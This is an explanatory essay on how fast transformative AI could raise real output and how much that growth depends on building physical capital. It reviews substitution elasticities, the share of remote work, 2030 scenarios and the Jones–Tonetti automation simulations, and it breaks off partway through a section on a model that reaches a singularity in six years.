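# How fast could transformative AI raise real output, and does that growth depend on physical deployment?

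## What would it mean for AI-driven growth to depend on physical deployment?

World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, and growth in the United States has stayed near 2 percent a year for a century and a half (Jones, 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). Artificial intelligence could raise those rates because it could supply more skilled labour, and wages take the largest share of income in rich economies. But an AI system by itself produces only information, such as text, designs and commands to other machines. Producing houses, meals and medicines also requires buildings, equipment, materials and energy. The speed of AI-driven growth therefore depends partly on how much extra output better thinking can get from existing equipment, and how much has to wait until somebody builds more.

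Transformative AI is AI that affects the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) uses the term in roughly this sense, and also compares the effect to that of the agricultural revolution. This definition doesn't specify what the AI can do, so a system that outdid people only at scientific research would count if it sped up technological progress enough. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023) instead calls AI transformative once machines can replace workers so well that building more machines drives growth on its own.

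Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do at least as well as skilled people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead sets the bar at the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes testing for this with the test batteries psychologists use on people. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, adds that the AI must do the work at a competitive cost, which matters for growth because few firms will replace a worker with a machine that costs more. An AI system could meet any of these definitions without the economy having changed much. Karnofsky thought AGI would probably prove transformative, but that doesn't establish how soon.

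### Output, capital and productivity

Real GDP is the value of all final goods and services that an economy produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. It includes only final products because, as CCCOnline's textbook chapter *Real GDP* explains, adding the value of a pizza parlour's flour to the value of its pizza would count the flour twice. Similarly, an AI service that a building firm buys raises GDP only through the buildings. GDP also equals the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*. A new data centre is investment, so it enters GDP as builders put it up.

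The capital stock is everything an economy has built and still uses to produce goods and services, such as machines, buildings, vehicles, power lines and computers. Investment adds to it each year, and wear and obsolescence subtract from it. Physical deployment means putting a technology to work through equipment such as robots, factories, power plants, vehicles and data centres. The part of AI-driven growth that depends on physical deployment is the part that would disappear if AI kept improving but the stock of equipment stayed as it is today. Any growth that remained would come from cognitive work alone.

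Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics starts from the equation Q = A × f(K, L), where Q is output, A the state of technology, K capital and L labour. Statisticians can't observe A directly, so they subtract the contribution of extra labour and capital from output growth and treat the remainder as TFP growth. The remainder reflects better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources to better uses, as well as new technology. The research organisation RAND contrasts TFP with capital deepening, which happens when each worker gets more or better equipment. A bakery that buys a second oven for the same bakers has deepened its capital. If it instead rearranges its shifts and gets more loaves from its existing oven, its TFP has risen.

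### Four routes from a capable AI to higher output

A capable AI could raise output in four ways, which differ in what somebody has to build first.

Cognitive work done with existing equipment needs the least physical deployment. An AI system can draft contracts, write software or plan delivery rounds without changes to offices or lorries. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models this case through 2030. In the model, AI takes on tasks in management, professional, sales and office jobs, while construction workers and electricians work as before and robotics does not advance rapidly.

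Even this route needs chips, data centres and power. Binder's technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) supplies figures for a rough estimate. A current server with eight AI chips performs about 30 quadrillion calculations a second. One quadrillion may be enough to match a human brain, so a server could match about 30 people working at once. It can also run for all 8,760 hours in a year, while a person works only about 2,000, so it could do the work of about 130 people. The server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and networking, and draws about 12 kilowatts. Doing the work of 100 million office workers would therefore take about 770,000 servers, which would cost about $325 billion and draw about 9 gigawatts of steady power.

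The estimate for the brain is uncertain, however, with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. If the true figure were a hundred times higher, the same workforce would need more than $30 trillion of equipment and about 900 gigawatts. Binder notes that AI is already far cheaper than people at transcription and routine translation. This makes the high figure look unlikely for much routine office work, but it is weaker evidence about the hardest jobs.

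Spending on AI infrastructure raises output more directly. A data centre counts towards GDP while it is being built, whether or not the AI inside later proves useful. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), observes that by 2025 this investment was "unmissable even in aggregate investment statistics". It includes the chips, the buildings, the cooling plant and the electricity supply, along with the factories that make them. A country that imports its chips gains less, because GDP subtracts imports. The effect on growth lasts only while the spending keeps rising, since a constant amount of construction each year holds GDP at a higher level without making it grow faster.

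AI could also find better techniques, which raise TFP once firms use them. Some, such as a faster algorithm or a better timetable, need almost no new equipment because they work on machines that firms already own. But a new battery chemistry needs laboratory tests, a pilot line and then a factory. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises the economist Ben Jones's argument that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation even with unlimited AI intelligence.

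New physical capital run by machines needs by far the most equipment. Today a factory is worth little without people to staff it. Tom Davidson uses laptops as an example in a 2021 post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The first billion extra laptops would make many workers more productive, but after ten billion, the next billion would hardly matter because nobody would be left to use them. If AI-controlled machines did the physical work too, a new factory could come with its own workforce, and part of its output could go into more factories and robots. That would take robots, machine tools, mines, steelworks and power plants, as well as the computers to run them. A humanoid robot uses much the same kinds of parts as a car. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that each robot body costs $30,000 in mass production and uses about one kilowatt of power.

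The routes contribute to one another. A data centre that counts as investment this year may run AI that does office work next year, and later research that makes robots cheaper. Anyone estimating AI's effect on growth has to specify which routes the estimate includes.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Anything that grows by a fixed percentage each year doubles in a fixed time. For an annual growth rate g, written as a decimal (0.07 for 7 percent), the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm. At low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer.

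| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years, if it starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 7 percent | 10.2 years | 2.0 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100 percent | 1 year | 1,024 |

Explosive growth means growth in world output of about 30 percent a year or more. Davidson chose this threshold in the Open Philanthropy post because it is ten times the modern rate. World output would double every two or three years instead of every 20 to 30. The electrification of Britain and the United States lasted from about 1880 to 1950, and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

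A one-time change can also produce a high growth rate. Suppose AI doubled what an economy could produce with its existing equipment and then added nothing more. Output would grow about 7 percent a year if that gain were spread over ten years, and more than 30 percent a year if it took two and a half. Growth would then fall back. Sustaining 30 percent growth requires a process that keeps enlarging the economy's capacity.

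Some calculations state growth as a continuous rate, which readers can easily mistake for an annual percentage. At a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, the economy is always expanding at a pace of 0.8 times its current size per year. Each addition starts to produce further additions at once, so the economy grows by about 123 percent in a year, not 80 percent. Similarly, a bank deposit at 80 percent interest grows to 1.8 times its starting value in a year if the bank adds interest once, at the end, and to 2.17 times if it adds interest monthly. If interest accrues continuously, the deposit grows to e^0.8, or about 2.23, times its starting value, where e is about 2.718. The doubling time at this continuous rate is ln 2 / 0.8, or about 0.87 years. An economy that doubles exactly once a year has a continuous rate of about 0.69.

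### How easily one input replaces another

Suppose a workshop has 100 bicycle frames and 200 wheels. More wheels will not let it make more bicycles. But a tailor who runs short of handmade cloth can use industrially made cloth instead, or the reverse. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, firms that want the most output for their money will buy σ percent more of it relative to the other. For frames and wheels, σ is zero. Trammell and Korinek note that σ is also low between food and other goods, which is why people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was much scarcer.

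Growth models usually build σ in through the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. With two inputs it reads:

Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. A and B measure how productive each unit of capital and labour is. AK and BL are therefore effective quantities, in which a machine that works twice as fast counts as two. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of capital relative to labour. The exponent ρ (rho) is another way to express σ and is negative when σ is below 1. When σ = 1, the function becomes Y = (AK)^a × (BL)^(1−a), which economists call Cobb–Douglas.

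A numerical example shows how much depends on σ. Capital and labour have equal weight, and both effective quantities start at 1, so output is also 1. Capital is then multiplied while labour stays fixed.

| σ | Output with 10 times the capital | Output with 1,000 times the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

With σ at 0.5, output stays below 2 however many machines the economy builds, because the quantity of labour is fixed. With σ above 1, output has no ceiling. Production can continue without labour, and accumulating capital can in principle sustain growth by itself. According to the evidence Trammell and Korinek cite, σ for capital and labour today is no higher than 1, which is why countries have not grown rich simply by adding machines.

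The inputs can also be tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, and Korinek and colleagues both model production as many tasks with σ below 1 between them; Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. Within any one task, both models treat people and machines as perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper. Growth can therefore be very fast even with a low σ between tasks, if machines can do every task and firms can build enough machines. A low σ makes growth slow when some tasks still need people, or need equipment that takes years to build. Such tasks are weak links, meaning that production cannot do without them and they limit output while they stay slow or scarce.

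### Slow acceleration or yearly doubling

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how fast AI could raise growth. Some, including Jones and Tonetti, expect growth to quicken over decades. Their model reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Others expect output to roughly double every year once machines do all the labour, as Binder calculates from US industrial data. The estimates differ partly because Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into GDP. The rest of the gap comes from different assumptions about how soon machines could take over the last tasks that need people, and how quickly an economy could build those machines.

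## How much output could rise if AI did all the cognitive work and none of the physical work?

Suppose AI did every task that a person can do with a computer and an internet connection, at almost no cost, while physical work went on as it does now. The rise in output would depend mainly on how much of the economy that work makes up and on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between it and physical work. Estimates of the share are fairly close together, but estimates of σ vary so much that the implied gain ranges from 20 percent to a factor of 300.

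### The share of work that AI could take over

The best-known estimate of the share dates from the Covid-19 pandemic. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) checked nearly 1,000 occupations in O*NET, a US government database that uses surveys to describe jobs. They ruled out an occupation if it met any of several conditions, such as that most of its workers are outdoors every day or that operating vehicles is very important to the job. People could do the remaining 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home. These jobs pay more on average, so they account for 46 percent of wages.

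The 37 percent figure is an upper bound because the method rules out only jobs with clear obstacles to working from home. It counts 98 percent of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home. Reclassifying the teachers would lower the share by about six percentage points.

In a 2025 article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett used the language model GPT-4o to label every task in the same database, and it classed 34 percent as remote. This is a share of tasks, so it is not directly comparable to the estimate that 37 percent of jobs can be done entirely from home. All five of the most important tasks were remote in only 13 percent of occupations, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. Barnett attributes the discrepancy to the pandemic lowering the standard for an acceptable service, so that a video call could count as a visit to the doctor.

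Tasks are a better unit than jobs for studying automation, since AI could do an architect's drawings without doing the site visits. But counting tasks gives them all the same weight, even though an hour of a lawyer's work costs more than an hour of a filing clerk's.

Remote work is also only a stand-in for cognitive work. Surgery takes a great deal of thought but also manual work, so Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, class it as physical, along with courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching. Korinek and colleagues instead include nurses and teachers in their cognitive group, which employs 62 percent of US workers.

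To calculate the effect on output, economists need the share of national income that now pays for the work AI would do. Workers receive about two thirds of US GDP, so jobs that account for 46 percent of wages account for about 31 percent of GDP. Jones and Tonetti use a share of one third, and the wider group in Korinek and colleagues' model accounts for 37 percent.

### What unlimited cognitive work would add

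Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if one group of tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. Let C be the output of those tasks and P the output of all the others. Total output Y follows a CES function, with weights a and b:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a × C^((σ−1)/σ) + b × P^((σ−1)/σ)

With σ below 1 the exponent is negative, so a larger C makes the first term on the right smaller, and the term vanishes as C becomes infinite. This leaves

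Y_new = b^(σ/(σ−1)) × P

Nobody can observe b directly. In a competitive economy, however, the share of spending that goes to the unchanged tasks equals the second term divided by the left-hand side. If s is the share that goes to the automated tasks, then

1 − s = b × (P/Y)^((σ−1)/σ)

Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) turns the right-hand side into b^(σ/(σ−1)) × P/Y, which is Y_new/Y. The gain is therefore

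Y_new/Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The formula needs only σ and today's spending share. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, and cognitive labour about a third.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2 percent) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive labour (s = 1/3) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

Perfect, free software would raise output by 1 to 6 percent. Free cognitive labour would raise it by 19 percent at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer (they print a factor of 1.18, but their formula gives 1.19). The US economy normally takes about nine years to grow by 19 percent. At σ = 0.5 the gain equals about 20 years of normal growth, and at σ = 0.75 about 60.

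AI could bring most of this gain without being close to infinitely productive. With σ at 0.5 and a cognitive share of one third, doubling the output of cognitive tasks raises total output by 20 percent. A tenfold increase raises it by 43 percent and a hundredfold increase by 49 percent, just short of the 50 percent ceiling.

Kording and Marinescu call this levelling off "intelligence saturation". In their model, one sector produces physical output with machines and workers, another produces intelligence with AI and workers, and the economy needs both. Their article *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* gives the example of a baseball batter who has an infinitely fast brain but still misses balls that are out of reach. They set σ between the two sectors at 0.6. At that value, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that automating cognitive labour could raise output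 to at most 1.84 times today's level.

Kording and Marinescu also simulate an economy in which AI capital doubles every six months and machines take over all intelligence tasks within five years. Wages rise quickly, then level off because physical output limits them. Wages no longer level off when they raise σ to 1.33. The simulation holds the stock of physical capital fixed, so nobody in it uses the new intelligence to build more machines. Kording and Marinescu also chose the weight of the physical sector for illustration. The model is therefore better evidence that gains would level off than of the level they would reach.

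### Moving people and equipment into physical work

In Jones and Tonetti's formula, the displaced office workers stay idle. If some of them became electricians or care workers, physical output would rise too, which would raise the ceiling on total output.

In Barnett's production function, 34 percent of work is remote and 66 percent is physical. With σ at 0.5 and unlimited remote work, output rises to 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times its starting level. Barnett then assumes that half of the displaced workers take physical jobs. This increases the physical workforce by 26 percent, from 66 to 83 percent of all workers, and raises the limit on output in proportion, to about 1.9 times its starting level. Barnett reports this result as a doubling of GDP, the most conservative case. If every displaced worker took a physical job, output would reach 2.3 times its starting level.

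However, Barnett's function contains no equipment, so 26 percent more physical workers produce 26 percent more physical work. In reality, a new electrician needs a van and tools, and a new care worker needs a care home with beds. We can roughly account for this by splitting GDP into three equal parts: cognitive labour, physical labour and capital. In the table, σ is the same between all three, and cognitive labour is free and unlimited.

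| What else changes | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All displaced workers take physical jobs, with today's equipment | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| The same, and the stock of equipment doubles | 2.4 | 3.0 | 6.8 |

The second row is optimistic, since it doubles the physical workforce and assumes that former office workers do physical work as well as the people already doing it. At σ = 0.5, doubling the equipment still adds as much output as free cognitive labour and the movement of workers combined, and at σ = 0.3 it adds nearly twice as much. So if σ is low, much of the benefit of cheap cognitive work would arrive only as fast as firms could equip more physical workers.

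With σ above 1, output can rise without limit as remote work increases, so the calculation has to specify how much remote work AI supplies. Barnett assumes that AI multiplies the supply by 100 to 1,000, which would take tens of billions of digital workers. Ten billion of them would need about 250 million Nvidia H100 chips, assuming each worker needs 100 trillion calculations a second. Barnett estimates that GDP would grow more than tenfold with σ at 10, and thinks this outcome is more likely than the doubling.

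"More than tenfold" is an understatement. With σ = 10, Barnett's production function gives about 30 times today's output when remote work grows 100-fold, and about 300 times when it grows 1,000-fold. With 1,000-fold growth, output is still 240 times today's level at σ = 4, but only 12 times at σ = 1 and 1.9 times at σ = 0.5. Whether σ is above or below 1 therefore matters much more than its exact value.

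Even a tenfold rise in output spread over ten years would be a one-time gain, and growth would average about 26 percent a year, slightly below the threshold for explosive growth.

### How easily can cognitive work replace physical work?

Dingel and Neiman warned against inferring output from their estimate of the share. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, they noted "likely important complementarities" between jobs that people can do at home and jobs that they can't. According to Kording and Marinescu, no one has directly measured σ between the two kinds of work. They borrowed their 0.6 from estimates for capital and labour in US manufacturing, and every other figure for σ in this debate also relies on a proxy.

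Barnett's main evidence comes from the pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to working from home in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Part of that fall happened because millions of people stopped working altogether. Barnett argues that output would have fallen much further if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. Fitting the production function to US data since 2008 gives σ = 12.9, though Barnett advises taking this number with "a huge grain of salt".

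Most of these people kept doing the same tasks in a different place. This shows that accountancy, for example, doesn't need an office, but it is little evidence that more accountancy could make up for a shortage of bricklayers. The jobs that moved were also the easiest to move, and the US government spent heavily to support the economy at the same time. GDP may also not have captured a fall in quality. Kording and Marinescu cite research in which pupils did significantly worse in school districts that taught online.

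Barnett accepts that the pandemic may have shown that a large share of tasks can be done remotely, rather than that σ is high, but argues that the gain from automation would be very large either way, because AI could then take over more of the work. This is only partly right. If 60 percent of all work could be done remotely, with σ at 0.5 and nobody changing jobs, the ceiling would rise from 1.5 to 2.5 times today's output, which is a big increase but far short of tenfold.

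Barnett also uses estimates of σ for skilled and unskilled labour, reasoning that people with degrees do most of the remote work. *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2024) pooled the published estimates and corrected them for measurement error and journals' preference for certain results. Most published estimates lie between 1 and 3, and Barnett takes the corrected value to be about 4. But an earlier version of the research, *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, used 729 estimates from 76 studies, and its corrections reduced σ for the United States to between 0.6 and 0.9. These estimates can't settle whether σ is above or below 1, because the result depends on the correction. Skill is also an imprecise proxy for remote work, since surgeons are highly skilled and call-centre workers often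 have no degree.

Jones and Tonetti instead start from estimates of σ between capital and labour. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 such estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and two problems of method. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as an upper limit on σ between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms can automate whole tasks, so capital replaces labour more easily across the economy than one task replaces another. Their argument is sound within their model, but other studies they cite put σ between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.7, so σ between tasks could exceed 0.3.

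Another test of σ is how a good's share of spending changes when the good becomes very cheap. The share shrinks if σ is below 1 and grows if σ is above 1. Food's share shrank, and US farming is now 1 or 2 percent of GDP. The share spent on British textiles grew after the invention of mechanical spinning and weaving.

As with farming, computers' share of income has ended up lower despite an enormous increase in computing power. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US private business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. This evidence is among the more relevant because computers already supply a form of cheap cognitive work. But it is limited, because past computers could do only a narrow range of tasks, and AI that did all cognitive work would have many more uses.

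Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between tasks or occupations are the most relevant here, but they disagree. Korinek and colleagues' value of 0.5 goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, but they note that other estimates exceed 1. Barnett takes 0.5 from studies of food and other goods and regards it as a pessimistic lower bound. Jones and Tonetti's value is 0.3.

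### Why a high σ today may not last

Even if we measured today's σ perfectly, we would not know how the economy would behave with 1,000 times as much cognitive work. Imagine an economy that only constructs buildings and needs one hour of office work for every hour of bricklaying. Of its 100 workers, 50 lay bricks and 50 do office work, which can be done equally well at home or at the office. Of the office workers, 34 work from home and 16 at the office. If remote work became slightly cheaper, firms would switch to it at once, and an economist would conclude that remote work replaces in-person work extremely easily.

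Now suppose AI supplies unlimited remote work. The 16 people at the office can become bricklayers, which raises output by 32 percent. If the 34 remote workers retrain too, output reaches double its original level. More remote work then adds nothing, because everyone is already laying bricks. The measured σ was high only because some of the in-person work was office work that could have been done just as well remotely.

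A real economy has many industries between these extremes. Its overall σ is a weighted average of how easily each industry can switch, and the weights change as AI spreads. The industries that can switch do so first, and then the ones that can't limit how much further output can rise. Barnett's calculation holds σ at 10 throughout, far outside the range of any data. At that value, an economy that gave up all farming, building, transport and nursing would still produce 30 percent of today's output.

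σ could stay high if people came to prefer virtual goods to physical ones, as some firms already choose video calls over business trips. Kording and Marinescu see this as the condition for very large gains. But such a shift is harder to imagine for food, housing and medical care, so values of σ below 1 are better supported for an increase as large as the one Barnett considers. Values from 0.3 to 0.6 imply that free cognitive labour would raise output by 19 to 84 percent with today's equipment, before any displaced workers found physical jobs.

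### How much of the gain could arrive by 2030?

These ceilings are undated. Korinek and colleagues add dates by modelling how fast AI spreads between 2026 and 2030. They published three scenarios in September 2026, without assigning them probabilities. Each scenario specifies how much human work AI can affect, how often people use it for that work, and how much productivity rises when they do. It also specifies how far AI replaces workers instead of helping them, and how easily the replaced workers find other jobs.

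| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of that work in which people use AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32 percent |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
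| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7 percent | +3.1 percent | +13 percent |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3 percent | +14 percent | +56 percent |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth of 15 percent a year would be far faster than in any year in the US since the Second World War, but only half the rate that counts as explosive. Displaced workers also move to new jobs less easily than in Barnett's calculation, so nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030, which holds output down.

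Even the scenarios in the last two rows of the table depend heavily on new capital. In the extreme scenario, TFP is only 13 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Most of the remaining rise in GDP comes from a capital stock that is 56 percent larger, and the additional capital has to be built within a few years.

How quickly that can happen depends on the elasticity of capital supply, which is the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the price of renting capital rises by 1 percent. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3 because automated cognitive work mostly needs computers, which firms can finance from around the world and install within a year or two. They acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would support a lower value. GDP in the extreme scenario is 32 percent higher with an elasticity of 3, but 21 percent higher if the elasticity is 1. If capital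 is available without limit at today's return, GDP is 43 percent higher and the capital stock is 82 percent larger.

The model has only one kind of capital, so it can't show how much of the increase in capital would be data centres and how much would be vans, workshops and factories. This matters because they take different lengths of time to build. The scenarios stop at 2030 largely because the model leaves out rapid advances in robotics.

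## If AI speeds up research, does growth still wait for physical deployment?

Free cognitive labour gives a one-time gain if production methods stay the same. But AI could also do research, and better methods could raise output repeatedly, partly by making robots and factories cheaper. Economists have built several models of this process, with results ranging from slightly faster growth in 2075 to infinite output within six years. The results differ mainly because of the economists' assumptions about the tasks that would still need people.

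### How research raises output

Growth economists describe research with an idea production function, which relates the flow of new ideas to the amount of research. Jones and Tonetti use a common form:

new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ

R is research spending, Q is the stock of ideas and q is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly the number of new ideas depends on research spending. At λ = 1, doubling the spending doubles the number of new ideas. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect later ones. It is positive if they make the next discovery easier and negative if researchers find the easy ideas first. Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1 and take a φ of −2 from earlier research. The percentage growth rate of the stock of ideas is then proportional to R/Q³, so once the stock has doubled, the same growth rate requires eight times as much research.

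These diminishing returns work against a feedback loop. Better ideas raise output, part of the extra output pays for more research, and that research produces more ideas. The strength of the loop is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1 percent. At a strength of 0.5, 1 percent more research adds 0.5 percent to output, which pays for more research that adds another 0.25 percent, and so on, with each addition half the size of the last. At a strength above 1, each addition is bigger than the one before, and growth accelerates until output becomes infinite at a definite date, which economists call a singularity. No real economy could reach it, so the result means only that growth would become extremely fast until something outside the model stopped it.

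Automation strengthens the loop because machines can multiply much faster than people. Jones and Tonetti build on a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which growth can explode if AI takes over every task in production and research, but bottlenecks can hold it back if some tasks aren't automated. Trammell and Korinek also treat explosive growth as possible in their survey. In a 2023 review, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed nine objections to explosive growth and found it plausible, but they advised against high confidence, partly because of physical bottlenecks in production.

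### From a discovery to a machine that uses it

A more efficient turbine is useful only after a factory has built it and a power company has installed it, whereas a better timetable can work with existing equipment. Economists call the turbine's kind of improvement embodied progress because it comes with new equipment and doesn't improve the turbines already in use.

The pace of investment then limits how fast a discovery can spread. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 percent of its output each year and starts with capital worth 2.5 years of output. Investment therefore adds about 8 percent to the capital stock each year, while wear removes 5 percent. At that pace, even if every purchase from now on used a new design, nearly half of all equipment would still be the old kind in 2036.

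However, their simulations leave this delay out. In their equations, a new idea immediately makes all machines more productive, including those already installed. They mention the difference between improving all capital and improving only new capital, but set it aside. On this count, the dates they calculate are more likely to be too early than too late.

### How much past growth came from automation?

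Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti estimate how much automation contributed to past US growth. In their model, production requires a fixed set of tasks, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 between them, but the methods for doing each task can change. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

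Switching a task from people to machines adds nothing to productivity by itself. Suppose a car plant buys a welding robot in the year when the robot costs exactly as much as the welders it replaces. The plant saves nothing that year. It gains later, because robots keep improving while people get only slightly better at welding. In symbols:

TFP growth = z + h + s × (m − h)

Here m is the yearly rate at which machines improve at the tasks they do, h is the corresponding rate for people, and z is productivity growth from all other sources. Capital's share of income, s, measures how much of the economy benefits from the machines' faster improvement.

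To separate these terms, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks, which no official statistic records. They used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches and summarises sources, to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. The estimated automated share for US private business was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

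The method also assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at what people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. They leave testing the assumption to later research.

They conclude that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. They then calculate what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but would not have taken over any more. Because σ is low, the economy would have spent less and less on these tasks as they became cheaper, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero instead of reaching 42 percent. At least 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have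 happened. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists, gives a lower figure of around half, but for overall economic growth, which also comes from adding equipment and workers.

The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Assumption | Machines' lead over people, points a year (at least) | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 (at least) |
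|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57 percent |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 | 87 percent |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134 percent |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.1 | not reported |

A loss of 134 percent means that productivity would have fallen. The last row is the most worrying. If Deep Research overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, sources other than automation could account for 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points of yearly TFP growth, and the method would no longer show that automation mattered much. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results. Automation plausibly drove much of past growth, but the 87 percent figure depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

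### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then add the idea production function and run the model forward. In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of automation in private business. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. The table gives the results from the March 2026 version.

| | AI continues the past | All machines improve as computers did |
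|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7 percent | 4 percent |
| Strength of the feedback loop | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth per year | 2.5 percent by 2075 | 6.1 percent in 2030, 9.6 percent in 2040 |
| Output per person, relative to the old trend | 1.13 times in 2060 | 2.4 times in 2040 |
| Singularity | none for at least 75 years | shortly before 2060 |

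Growth accelerates slowly in the first simulation because people keep doing many tasks for a long time. People still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. If machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, that share would halve in 41 years. At 4 percent a year, it would halve in 17. The automation rate rises during both simulations because automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation, but it starts from these low values.

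Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last tasks. In one version machines eventually do everything, in another people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, and in a third the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If AI continues past trends, the three paths look the same for 75 years and then diverge. Growth explodes in the first case. In the second it falls to a low rate, because people's productivity at the remaining tasks rises only 0.5 percent a year. In the third it climbs very slowly towards 19 percent a year. In the faster simulation, output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

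The faster simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, but actual US growth has stayed near 2 percent. If the faster growth began now, the simulation's later dates would come several years later.

With the chosen parameters, about four fifths of the effect of new ideas on output comes through better machines in the first simulation, and more than nine tenths in the second. But the model assumes that all equipment is interchangeable, that firms can move it to any task without delay, and that a robot, a chip plant or a power station starts working as soon as someone pays for it.

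Jones and Tonetti have since revised their numbers. In slides Jones presented in May 2026, the first simulation barely changes. In the second, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040, when output per person is 3.2 times the old trend. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July blog post, reports that the revised paper also lowers σ to 0.2. A lower σ alone would weaken the feedback loop, so the revision presumably changed other inputs too. Growth of 13 percent would be more than six times the historical US rate, but less than half the rate that counts as explosive.

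### How another model reaches a singularity in six years

In the model of Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), a singularity arrives much sooner, within six years, if AI does all software research and automation elsewhere is 5 percent.

Part of the gap comes from different starting points. The six years begin once software research is fully automated, so they exclude the time needed to automate it. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation proceeds task by task from its 2020 level, and eliminating human tasks takes up most of the 40 years before the singularity.

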